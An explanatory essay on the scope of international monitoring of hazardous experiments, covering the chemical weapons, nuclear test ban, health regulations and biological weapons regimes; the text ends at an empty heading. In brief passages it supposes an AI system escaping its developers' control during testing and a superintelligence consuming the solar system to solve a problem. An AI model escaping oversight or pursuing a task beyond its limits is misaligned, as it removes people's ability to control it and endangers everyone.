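# What international monitoring of potentially catastrophic experiments covers, and what it should cover

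## What is a catastrophic experimental hazard, and what does it mean to monitor one?

Almost all scientific research is harmless to anyone outside the laboratory, but a small part is or may be dangerous. A catastrophic experimental hazard is a way in which research, testing or development could cause harm on a global scale, either by accident or because somebody later misuses the results. For example, a modified virus could escape and start a pandemic, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system could escape its developers' control during testing. International monitoring consists of the rules and bodies through which states learn of research that may pose such hazards, assess it and follow it. No single body does this for every field. Weapons treaties, health regulations, environmental agreements and expert panels each cover some of this research, and some falls under none of them.

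The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm. A hazard becomes a risk only when its likelihood and consequences are taken into account. An experiment can therefore be hazardous before anyone knows how likely it is to cause harm. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), still counts the test as a risk at the time, because people have to decide using the knowledge they have, as anyone who monitors experiments must.

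### Experiments, disasters and wars

Experiments are only one possible source of global catastrophe. In a 2004 book reviewed in *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), the American judge Richard Posner sorted the sources into four groups: natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, unintended consequences of productive activity, and deliberate attacks. His main examples were, respectively, an asteroid impact, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, global warming and bioterrorism.

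What a monitoring body could usefully do depends on the hazard. Dangerous asteroids don't result from anyone's decision, so astronomers can only look for them and try to deflect them. Warming comes from countless ordinary acts over more than a century, and no regulator could have prevented it by refusing permission for one of them. Governments decide to go to war, and diplomacy and arms control exist to deal with those decisions. An experiment has a date, a place, somebody in charge and usually a funder, so someone can ask beforehand what might go wrong and, if the answer is bad enough, call it off.

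The boundaries between these categories are not strict. A terrorist might follow a method that a university published in good faith. In that case, the research is the experimental hazard, and the attack is a matter for police and armies. Posner's selection is also dated. He set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat, and two decades have passed since then.

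### How bad is "catastrophic"?

Global catastrophes are usually defined by death toll. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill 10% or more of the world's population, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The 10% threshold is only a rough reference point. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found that definitions vary across the field, and that the common ones refer more loosely to the death of a significant fraction of humanity or to a significant worldwide loss of well-being. It describes COVID-19 as one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history, although the pandemic killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

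The threshold for a global catastrophe is high, and for experiments it mainly serves to exclude smaller hazards. A laboratory leak that kills a few thousand people is a terrible accident but not a global catastrophe. However, nobody can know in advance how many people an experiment might kill. The same leak with a more contagious virus might kill many more, so monitoring has to be based on the plausible worst case rather than the typical one.

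Existential risk is the graver idea. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's later, shorter definition of it as a risk that threatens to destroy "humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would also pass the 10% mark, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship might count as an existential catastrophe without killing anything like a tenth of humanity. Survivors of a pandemic that killed one person in ten could rebuild and write better safety rules, whereas nobody could apply the lessons of an existential catastrophe.

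### Three classes of experiment

Experiments that might do harm on this scale fall into three classes: biological, physical and artificial.

Biological experiments involve living things and the agents that infect them. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

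Physical experiments act on matter, energy or the environment. The oldest example is the 1945 bomb test. Others include particle colliders, whose safety physicists have reviewed several times, and outdoor trials of ways to cool the climate.

Artificial experiments build, train or test AI systems. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent system that is given a mathematical problem and converts the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve it. Unlike the mousepox virus, this system is hypothetical.

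In this classification, "artificial" refers only to AI systems. A bacterium with a synthetic genome is artificial in the everyday sense, as is mirror life, a proposed kind of organism made from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Both count as biology here because they would do damage by growing and spreading. Some projects will belong to both classes. If an AI system helps to design a virus, for example, a monitoring regime that covers only one class may miss part of the work.

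### Three routes to harm

Accident is the most familiar route. A technician catches the virus, or a containment system fails.

Another hazard is deliberate misuse, in which somebody uses the materials or findings of honest research to hurt people. The World Health Organization calls research dual-use when it has peaceful and beneficial purposes but others could intentionally misuse what it produces. A published paper may enable such misuse long after the experiment has ended safely.

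There is also well-meant action with unforeseen effects, in which people do exactly what they set out to do and the world responds in a way they did not expect. Rhodes and Kemp added this category to the World Health Organization's spectrum of biological risks, placing it between accidents and deliberate misuse. Their example is the release of a biological control agent, an organism that people set loose against a pest, without an understanding of what it will do to health. (They added one more category, for natural threats that human activity makes worse, such as resistance to antibiotics. It has little to do with experiments.)

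The gap that Rhodes and Kemp pointed to in their 2019 survey has since narrowed. The World Health Organization's 2022 definition of biorisk covers events that arise from "accidents, inadvertent or deliberate misuse" of the life sciences. Inadvertent misuse is close to what Rhodes and Kemp had in mind, though "misuse" is an odd word for a licensed release that followed every rule.

The routes deserve separate names because the safeguards against them differ. Sealed rooms and protective suits reduce accidents, while locks, background checks and limits on access make theft harder. None of these prevents harm from a planned release by careful, well-intentioned people, because they intend the organism to leave the building. Only an assessment before the release could help, and it will catch only the effects that somebody thinks to look for.

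One project can also lead to harm by more than one route. The mousepox researchers meant well, and their unforeseen result harmed nobody. They then quickly published the work in the open scientific literature. According to Bostrom, scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, so the worry had moved from how a virus behaved in mice to what a reader might do with the paper.

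### What monitoring consists of

Arms-control specialists use "monitoring" narrowly, to mean collecting information. In the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), for example, monitoring supplies the data, and analysts may then detect from it that a state is pursuing weapons. For hazardous experiments, the word has to cover five functions: finding out, assessing, warning, verifying and stopping.

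Finding out means learning that an experiment is planned or under way, whether from an official declaration, a public register or a satellite image. Assessing it means working out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how far the damage would reach. Warning means telling the people who would be harmed what the assessment found, early enough for them to act on it. Verifying means checking whether promises are kept. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2010) describes it as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. Stopping means that someone with the authority suspends or forbids the work.

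Most existing bodies perform one or two of these. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the science for governments, but it cannot inspect a power station or close one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons mainly carries out inspections. It oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty in force since 1997 that bans chemical weapons. Rhodes and Kemp put the organisation's size, as of 2019, at about 500 staff with a yearly budget of around €70 million. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, also bans a whole category of weapon, but at that time it had a support unit of three people and no system of verification.

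The World Health Organization's powers in health emergencies are similarly uneven. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, it receives reports from states and can alert the rest of the world, but it cannot freely check what those states tell it. An expert panel had recommended giving it full authority to investigate outbreak sites without restrictions, but *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB*, a statement in Scoop, notes that the latest amendments did not include this.

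If one function is missing, the others may not work. Inspectors cannot visit a laboratory they don't know about, and an expert panel's finding that an experiment is reckless achieves little if no one can halt the experiment. An international body's involvement is therefore not enough to count a hazard as monitored, because it also matters which of the five functions the body performs.

### Planned activities and harmful events

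Regimes also differ in what triggers their duties. Under an activity trigger, duties begin when someone plans to do something hazardous, before the work starts, while under an event trigger they begin once harm has occurred or seems to be starting.

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), states must report certain events. The amended text published by the Council of the European Union requires a state to assess events on its territory and to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of that assessment if an event may constitute an international public health emergency. A government does not have to report a laboratory's plan to make an influenza virus more contagious under this article. If the virus escapes and people fall ill, the government must assess that event.

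The best example of both triggers in one set of rules is the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), reproduced by the Centre for International Law and adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body for developing international law. The articles apply to lawful activities that risk significant harm to other countries, and they expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is the kind of risk these experiments pose. The state where such an activity will take place must require prior authorisation and base its decision on an assessment of the risk. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their reply before it decides. If an emergency arises later,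 it must notify them again without delay.

A country that has been told nothing but has reasonable grounds for concern can demand an explanation. While the two sides consult, it can ask for precautions and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the work. As written, this comes close to covering all five functions.

The articles have serious limits, though. The state that hosts the activity does the assessment itself, may withhold information vital to its national security, and may go ahead even if consultations fail, as long as it takes the other side's interests into account. The articles also cover only harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences", which fits a dangerous research paper badly. They are not a treaty, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a page last updated in July 2015, lists no agreement based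 on them.

An event trigger works tolerably well when harm starts small and grows. A few dozen cases of a new disease leave time for isolation and tracing, so a warning within a day helps a great deal. The trigger fails when the harm is irreversible by the time anyone notices. Bostrom calls waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience "unworkable" for existential risks, because there may be no one left to learn. In the extreme case, a speculative collider accident would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light, leaving no time to report it. A less exotic example is a self-spreading organism, which nobody can recall once it is established in the wild, even if the government concerned reports it promptly.

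But activity triggers depend on somebody recognising the danger beforehand, and the mousepox work looked like pest control. A trigger broad enough to catch surprises of that kind will also catch many harmless projects, whose researchers will resent the paperwork and may learn to describe their work so as to avoid it. An event trigger does not require such foresight. Rhodes and Kemp observe that health surveillance may pick up the effects of a new threat before anyone has identified its source. It is probably sensible to use both, relying mainly on the activity trigger wherever harm would be hard to undo.

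An activity trigger needs a list or rule specifying which plans scientists and governments must report, and whoever draws it up must decide whose work counts, in which fields and for what purposes. This is the question of scope: which potentially catastrophic experiments international monitoring now covers, which comparable ones it leaves out, and which it should cover.

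## How does a treaty decide what it covers?

Drafters have only a few ways to set a treaty's scope. They can list the things to be controlled, forbid anything done for a certain purpose, or forbid a physical act whatever its purpose. They can also leave activities unrestricted and require governments to report certain events. The CWC combines a list with a purpose rule, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids an act, and the IHR require governments to report events.

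None of these three texts was written to prevent catastrophic experiments. The CWC covers substances that cannot reproduce, and it is hard to see how a laboratory accident with one of them could kill a tenth of humanity. But anyone drafting rules for more dangerous research will probably borrow from these texts, and governments have worked with each of them long enough to show where its wording fails.

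### The CWC: a list inside a wider ban

Under the general purpose criterion in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful ends; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

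Under the rule, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine as a disinfectant, but the same gas is a chemical weapon if a soldier drops a cylinder of it on a town. The wording on types and quantities helps because inspectors can't inspect an intention, but they can ask why a small research laboratory needs a tonne of a poisonous chemical.

No inspectorate could monitor every toxic chemical, so the CWC also has an Annex on Chemicals with three lists, called schedules. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes Schedule 1 as the most toxic chemicals known from weapons programmes, together with key ingredients for the final stage of making them. Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals with wider legitimate uses. Scheduled chemicals are subject to declaration and verification duties, which are especially strict for Schedule 1, according to the website Costanzi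 Research. Large plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals also face declarations and some inspections. The schedules mainly guide inspections, and the ban also covers chemicals that are not on them.

Even for Schedule 1 chemicals, the CWC's Verification Annex exempts a laboratory from declaration if it makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. This exemption is sensible for poisons, because they don't multiply, but it would be a poor model for work on viruses, where one infected technician may be enough to start an epidemic.

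#### How the Novichoks got onto the list

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Rumours about them circulated for years. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered them in 2011, but the treaty's schedules of chemicals did not change. Kelle, a former OPCW official, reports that the board had no information it could confirm, because published accounts disagreed about the molecules' structure and nobody had released verifiable data on their toxicity.

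In March 2018 someone used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. A second poisoning that June, in nearby Amesbury, killed a woman. The agent was on no schedule, but it was still a chemical weapon under Article II because whoever used it meant to kill. Calling the schedules a "list of banned chemicals" is therefore a little misleading. But routine monitoring had a gap, because a laboratory could have worked on the agent for a stated research purpose without its government having to declare any Schedule 1 activity.

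Closing the gap took 27 months. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment in October 2018, and Russia proposed its own in November. The OPCW's Executive Council approved the joint proposal in January 2019 and voted down the Russian one in February. Members then had 90 days to object. Russia objected to the approval and Burundi objected to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the full conference of member states. Russia then dropped one disputed group of chemicals, and the conference adopted both proposals in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to a guidance note from the OPCW (2020). They were the first additions to the lists since 1997, as Chemistry World reported.

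The sponsors of the joint proposal tried to avoid having to do this again for every variant. They described two families of molecules, each with four positions where chemists could attach different carbon chains of up to ten atoms. Kelle counts 879 possible chains, leaving out ring-shaped ones. Two of the positions can hold any of these chains or a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two are on the same nitrogen atom, so their order doesn't matter, and together they allow 386,760 combinations of chains. Multiplying 880 by 880 by 386,760 gives about 300 billion molecules. Russia, whose own entries for the same two families covered seven molecules, was among the critics who complained that some of these might not be very toxic.

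In August 2020, less than three months after the new schedule took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent that the schedules still did not cover, even though they now included 300 billion chemicals. Its structure combined features of two of the new entries but fit none of them. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

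The general purpose criterion clearly covered the Navalny poisoning, but that did little to establish the facts. In October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other states used a formal CWC procedure to put four questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. The following month 55 states repeated the request but took no further action, although the CWC would have let them ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection on another state's territory. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have produced more than circumstantial evidence, and expects that it would have divided the members further.

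### The test ban: one physical act

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* is much simpler. Article I forbids the parties to carry out a nuclear weapon test explosion or "any other nuclear explosion". It doesn't list devices or make an exception for peaceful purposes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the ban covers both military and civilian explosions. Using a nuclear charge to dig a harbour, for example, would break the treaty.

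#### What the sensors can detect

Someone has to notice an explosion before anyone can complain about it. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, by the treaty's organisation in Vienna, describes a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, about 90% of which are running. The stations are of four types, and the conference abstract *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* gives the planned number of each:

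- 170 seismic stations record vibrations in the ground.
- 60 infrasound stations pick up sound in the air that is too low for human ears.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, where it travels so far that a handful of stations can cover most of the world.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of them can also detect radioactive noble gases.

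Vibrations and sound show where an explosion happened and roughly how big it was. Radioactivity can prove that it was nuclear, which vibrations and sound cannot, because a large enough pile of ordinary explosive also shakes the ground. Radioactive noble gases are especially useful after an underground test, since they may seep out through the rock while the particles stay trapped.

The designers wanted a network that could detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere on Earth, roughly a fifteenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It often detects smaller explosions. The CTBTO reports that the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, and the first of those was probably smaller than a kiloton.

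#### What lies outside the ban

Because the treaty forbids only nuclear explosions, a good deal of weapons research remains lawful. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives but choose its amount or arrangement so that no self-sustaining chain reaction starts. The United States treats these experiments as permitted. The ban does not cover missile tests or computer simulations of warheads either. Even conventional blasts of 300 tonnes or more are lawful, but the treaty provides for states to report them voluntarily so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear tests.

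The test ban treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States and other nuclear powers have taken the term to mean any explosion with a nuclear yield, however small. Under that reading, a tiny test in a steel chamber would violate the ban but could easily go undetected by the sensors, so countries can make accusations that nobody can settle from a distance. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026, Associated Press) reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

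According to Lederer, the United Nations worries that a new nuclear test could set off further tests and another arms race. A modern test is very unlikely to cause a global disaster by itself, but the arms race could lead to a war that does. An experiment far too small for the sensors to detect could contribute to the same arms race.

#### A network without a treaty in force

The treaty has been open for signature since 1996 but has never entered into force. The drafters avoided lists when they wrote the ban, but they required ratification by 44 listed states before the treaty could take effect. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing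 Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it is not one of the 44.

The network runs anyway because the drafters required the verification system to be ready on the day the treaty entered into force. So the signatories set up a commission in 1996 to build it, and engineers finished most of the work without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Lassina Zerbo, who then led the commission, said in EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* that his staff were operating the network "as if we were into force". The network also records earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and meteor strikes, which gives governments a reason to keep paying for it.

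Until the treaty is in force, the organisation can use its network to detect an explosion and alert governments, but it cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test. Its funding is also less secure than it would be under a binding treaty. By August 2026, funding problems were threatening the monitoring work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

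### The IHR: any event that could spread

The International Health Regulations (IHR) originally applied to a fixed list of diseases. According to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the list had six diseases in 1969, and only cholera, plague and yellow fever after amendments in 1973 and 1981. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was a new disease when it appeared in late 2002, so it wasn't on the list and governments had no duty under the IHR to report it. World Health Organization members had called for a revision as early as 1995, and SARS prompted them to complete it. They adopted the new text on 23 May 2005, and it took effect on 15 June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* from Bahrain's Ministry of Health.

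The 2005 text defines its scope by events instead of diseases. An event is any "manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", and a disease is any illness that could seriously harm people, whatever its origin. The rule can therefore cover a natural outbreak, a laboratory leak, a chemical spill or a deliberate attack. Lawyers call this an all-hazards approach, but the hazard must be able to make people ill, so an AI system that copied itself out of a laboratory would not be covered on that ground alone.

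#### The four questions

Governments decide what to report with the help of a flow chart in Annex 2. A short list survives there. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza always goes to the World Health Organization. For other events that might be of international concern, including those with an unknown cause, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the event's impact on public health serious?
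2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify.

Suppose two technicians at a laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses develop pneumonia, and a nurse who treated them then falls ill. Tests find a virus never before seen in people. The impact counts as serious even with only three cases, because Annex 2 tells officials to look for infections among health staff. The event is also unusual, because the virus is new. Those two yes answers already require the government to notify the WHO. If one technician flew abroad before the symptoms began, the answer to the question about spread is also yes. Officials can only guess at the answer about travel and trade at this point, but the government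 does not need it.

Annex 1 allows 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and the 24 hours for notification start when that assessment ends. If everyone follows the rules, the World Health Organization could therefore hear about the cluster within three days of the national authorities hearing about it.

The definition arguably also covers the failure of the air filter a week earlier, when nobody was ill, because the failure created a potential for disease and, under Annex 2, an event may be serious with few or no human cases. Much would depend on whether the laboratory told the health ministry. The definition can therefore apply from the time the filter failed, before there was a patient, but not as early as the research proposal.

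The government also answers these questions about events in its own country, and it may lose tourists and exports if it answers yes. It has to consider that risk when it answers the question about travel and trade. The World Health Organization may act on reports from other sources and ask a government to verify them, which makes it harder to keep an outbreak secret. But an unpublicized accident with no patients would produce few such reports.

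#### The 2024 amendments

Changes to the IHR bind every party that does not object within a fixed period, so the IHR can be updated faster than most treaties. The latest changes, adopted in June 2024 in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), add a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", which applies only to communicable diseases. They also require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the IHR, and they set up a committee that helps states carry out the rules but cannot enforce them. Members turned down a proposal for an earlier, lower level of alert, and the amendments create no duty to report planned research.

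For most of the 197 parties, the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Eleven states had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven wanted approval from their parliaments first and may yet accept. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have objected on political grounds, mainly sovereignty. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were on a slower timetable because they had rejected an earlier change to the deadlines. A WHO notice (2024) gave such states until 19 March 2026 to object, and the amendments were due to take effect for them in September 2026.

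Some states rejected the amendments, so different states may work from different versions of the rules in the next emergency. The basic duty to assess and notify still applies to the states that rejected the amendments, because it predates them.

### Choosing between the techniques

| Technique | What it covers | Trigger | Who must report | How it is updated | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
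| List (CWC schedules) | Named chemicals and families of chemicals | Making or handling them, usually above a set quantity | The state where the work takes place | Council decision, then 90 days for objections | A new agent is on no list |
| General purpose criterion (CWC Article II) | Any toxic chemical without a permitted purpose | Intended use | States that hold chemical weapons | Needs no update for new chemicals | Intent is hard to prove |
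| Ban on an act (CTBT) | Any nuclear explosion | The explosion itself | Nobody; sensors do the work | Amendment that any party can block | Very small tests escape detection, and key states stay out |
| Event rule (IHR) | Any event that may become an international health emergency | The event, then two "yes" answers | The state where it happens | Amendment that binds all who do not object | Late or missing reports |

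Lists are attractive because an inspector can compare a sample with an entry, but the comparison can be difficult. Kelle notes that an entry for a whole family of molecules may be clear to a chemist but useless to a customs officer, and that software to help non-chemists still needs development. A public list also shows a poisoner which chemicals it leaves out, though nobody has shown that the people who attacked Navalny chose their agent because it was unlisted. Compute thresholds, which identify AI systems by the amount of computation used to train them, have a similar weakness because developers can find ways to get more capability from less computation.

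A treaty that defines what it covers by purpose can apply to substances its drafters didn't know about. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covered Novichoks before any official outside the weapons programmes knew what they were. But inspectors can't determine purpose by examining a chemical alone, because one laboratory may hold it for a permitted use and another for use as a weapon.

For hazardous experiments, a more important defect of purpose rules is that research is a permitted purpose. A scientist who works honestly on something terribly dangerous complies with the general purpose criterion, and most accidents and unforeseen effects will come from honest work. The treaty on environmental modification has the same defect, since it bans only hostile uses. Purpose rules can help against misuse, but a regime that also aims to prevent accidents has to take account of how dangerous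 the work is, whatever the researcher intends.

The test ban avoids both problems because a nuclear explosion is the same thing now as it was in 1996, and the ban applies whatever the reason for setting one off. But monitoring the ban depends on explosions shaking the ground and releasing radioactive gas into the air. Neither a culture of modified virus nor a computer training an AI system gives off a signal that a sensor on another continent could detect. For most dangerous research, someone on site has to report the work or let an inspector in.

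The CWC's combination of a purpose rule and schedules is probably the most useful of the three models. The purpose rule makes a new weapon illegal from the start, and the schedules give inspectors a manageable routine. Its weak point is the 27 months it took to amend the schedules after an attack. The OPCW's scientists could avoid much of that delay if they had the power to list a chemical provisionally, pending a vote by member states. Governments might well refuse to grant that power, because a provisional listing would bring new inspections before they had agreed to them. The BWC also has a general purpose criterion but has no list.

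## Which biological experiments does any international body watch?

International bodies review very few biological experiments before they begin. Research on the smallpox virus is the main exception, because the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews each project and inspects the two laboratories that hold the virus. Most other experiments fall under treaties about weapons or modified organisms, guidance that governments can ignore, or national rules that vary by country.

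### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the BWC forbids governments to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that they cannot justify by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It doesn't mention research and, like the CWC's general purpose criterion, it permits work done for peaceful purposes. A scientist may therefore make a virus more contagious to understand pandemics, even if an accident with that virus could kill millions.

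No international body checks whether governments obey the BWC's ban on weapons, either. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's role until 1992.

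Instead of inspections, the Biological Weapons Convention relies on yearly reports called confidence-building measures, which its members agreed on in 1986 and expanded in 1991. The reports cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Only about half of the members submit one in a typical recent year, and no one verifies the contents. Because the reports mainly describe facilities and programmes, a reader may learn that a laboratory exists but not which experiments its staff plan to do. The small support unit that collects the reports grew from three posts to four after the 2022 review conference.

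A government that suspects another can call a consultation or complain to the United Nations Security Council. Russia did both in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine and the United States said were doing public health work. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia wanted. The United States, Britain and France, which each have a veto, voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

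### The argument over inspections

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated a protocol that would have given it an inspectorate. Under the draft, governments would have declared biodefence programmes, the highest-containment laboratories and some other sites, and accepted visits to them. The United States rejected the text in July 2001. At the review conference that December, it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned without agreement.

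American officials argued that biology is unusually hard to inspect. The tanks that grow a vaccine strain can also grow a weapon, a dangerous quantity fits in a small room, and staff can sterilise the room before inspectors arrive. Inspections would therefore miss cheats while exposing honest countries' defences against biological attack and their companies' trade secrets. A clean inspection report might even help a cheat by giving false reassurance. The Obama administration reviewed the question in 2009 and also declined to reopen the negotiations, saying that a protocol would not achieve meaningful verification.

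Supporters of inspection reply that inspectors can detect a weapons program without finding the flask. In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors noticed that the country had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents. As for trade secrets, the CWC's inspectors already visit commercial chemical plants under rules that protect confidential information.

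Both sides can cite Iraq. The import records exposed a lie, but Iraq had lost a war, and the inspectors had powers that no government would accept in a normal treaty. Iraq also disclosed much more after a senior official defected in August 1995.

The American argument seems strong for a government determined to hide a weapons programme. It is much weaker for accidents in civilian research, because a university team studying influenza usually wants to publish its work and has little reason to remove evidence before an inspection. Preventing accidents would require honest declarations and competent review before experiments begin, with surprise inspections as a backup. The 2001 draft was not designed for that and would probably have missed many of the relevant experiments.

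The American position has since shifted, at least in public. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would work.

### The current talks in Geneva

At the 2022 review conference, members set up a working group to strengthen the BWC. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, lists the seven areas on which the group has to make recommendations:

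- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness
- organisation, institutions and money

None of the seven is about accidents in civilian laboratories, though better transparency reports would at least show other governments where the riskiest laboratories are.

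The group held its ninth and second-to-last session in August 2026, leaving five days for negotiation. Delegates made progress in small groups, especially on a proposed mechanism to review science and technology, but remained far apart on transfer controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials, equipment and expertise for peaceful work, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that might help someone build a weapon. This dispute matters for verification because members are negotiating the seven areas as a package, and a government that gets nothing on access can withhold consent to the rest.

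When the final session opened on 7 December 2026, members had still not agreed on the group's report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to reach consensus that week and complained that the convention has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, the recommendations under discussion included "a path" towards stronger compliance and verification, which falls far short of an inspectorate. If members agree on the report, it goes to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which also decides by consensus.

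### Resolution 1540 and the Cartagena Protocol

The BWC binds governments. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to prohibit terrorists and other private actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for related materials, guard them, and control their export.

Resolution 1540 covers civilian laboratories, but only to prevent theft and diversion. A government that follows it will make a university lock its freezers and vet its shipments, but the resolution does not limit which experiments the university runs. A Security Council committee reads governments' reports on their laws and helps arrange assistance, but it does not inspect laboratories.

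The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the main global treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. It covers living modified organisms, including viruses with new combinations of genes. Before anyone first ships such an organism to another member country for release into the environment, the importing country must receive information about the risks and give its consent.

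The Cartagena Protocol's consent rule covers shipments between countries, so it doesn't apply to an experiment that stays in one country. It also exempts organisms shipped to a sealed laboratory, provided that the shipment meets the importing country's standards. The protocol does set a general duty to develop and handle modified organisms in a way that prevents or reduces risk. It also requires a government to warn its neighbours if a release on its territory may spread to them and do significant harm. The protocol therefore applies to contained research, but no international body reviews projects under it. The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina are not parties.

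### What the WHO can do

The WHO publishes the guidance that best fits hazardous civilian research. Its laboratory manuals cover containment and security, and its 2022 framework on the responsible use of the life sciences advises institutions, funders and journals to assess a project's possible harms at every stage from proposal to publication. In 2024 the World Health Assembly passed a resolution urging governments to manage laboratory risks better. These documents apply to work that involves neither a weapon nor a release, but they are not binding.

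After smallpox was eradicated, governments agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk. A WHO committee reviews every research proposal that involves the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both sites roughly every two years. The Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health run a similar scheme for rinderpest, a cattle disease that has also been eradicated.

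These schemes come close to performing all five functions of monitoring, which suggests that governments can accept international review of dangerous research. But conditions were unusually favourable because everyone could name the virus, very few laboratories had it, and no company depended on it.

The smallpox scheme also covers only one virus. In the mid-2010s a Canadian team recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature. Because horsepox isn't smallpox, the team didn't need the WHO committee's approval, and the committee heard about the work afterward. Critics worried mainly that the same methods could be used to recreate smallpox.

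### The bird flu papers

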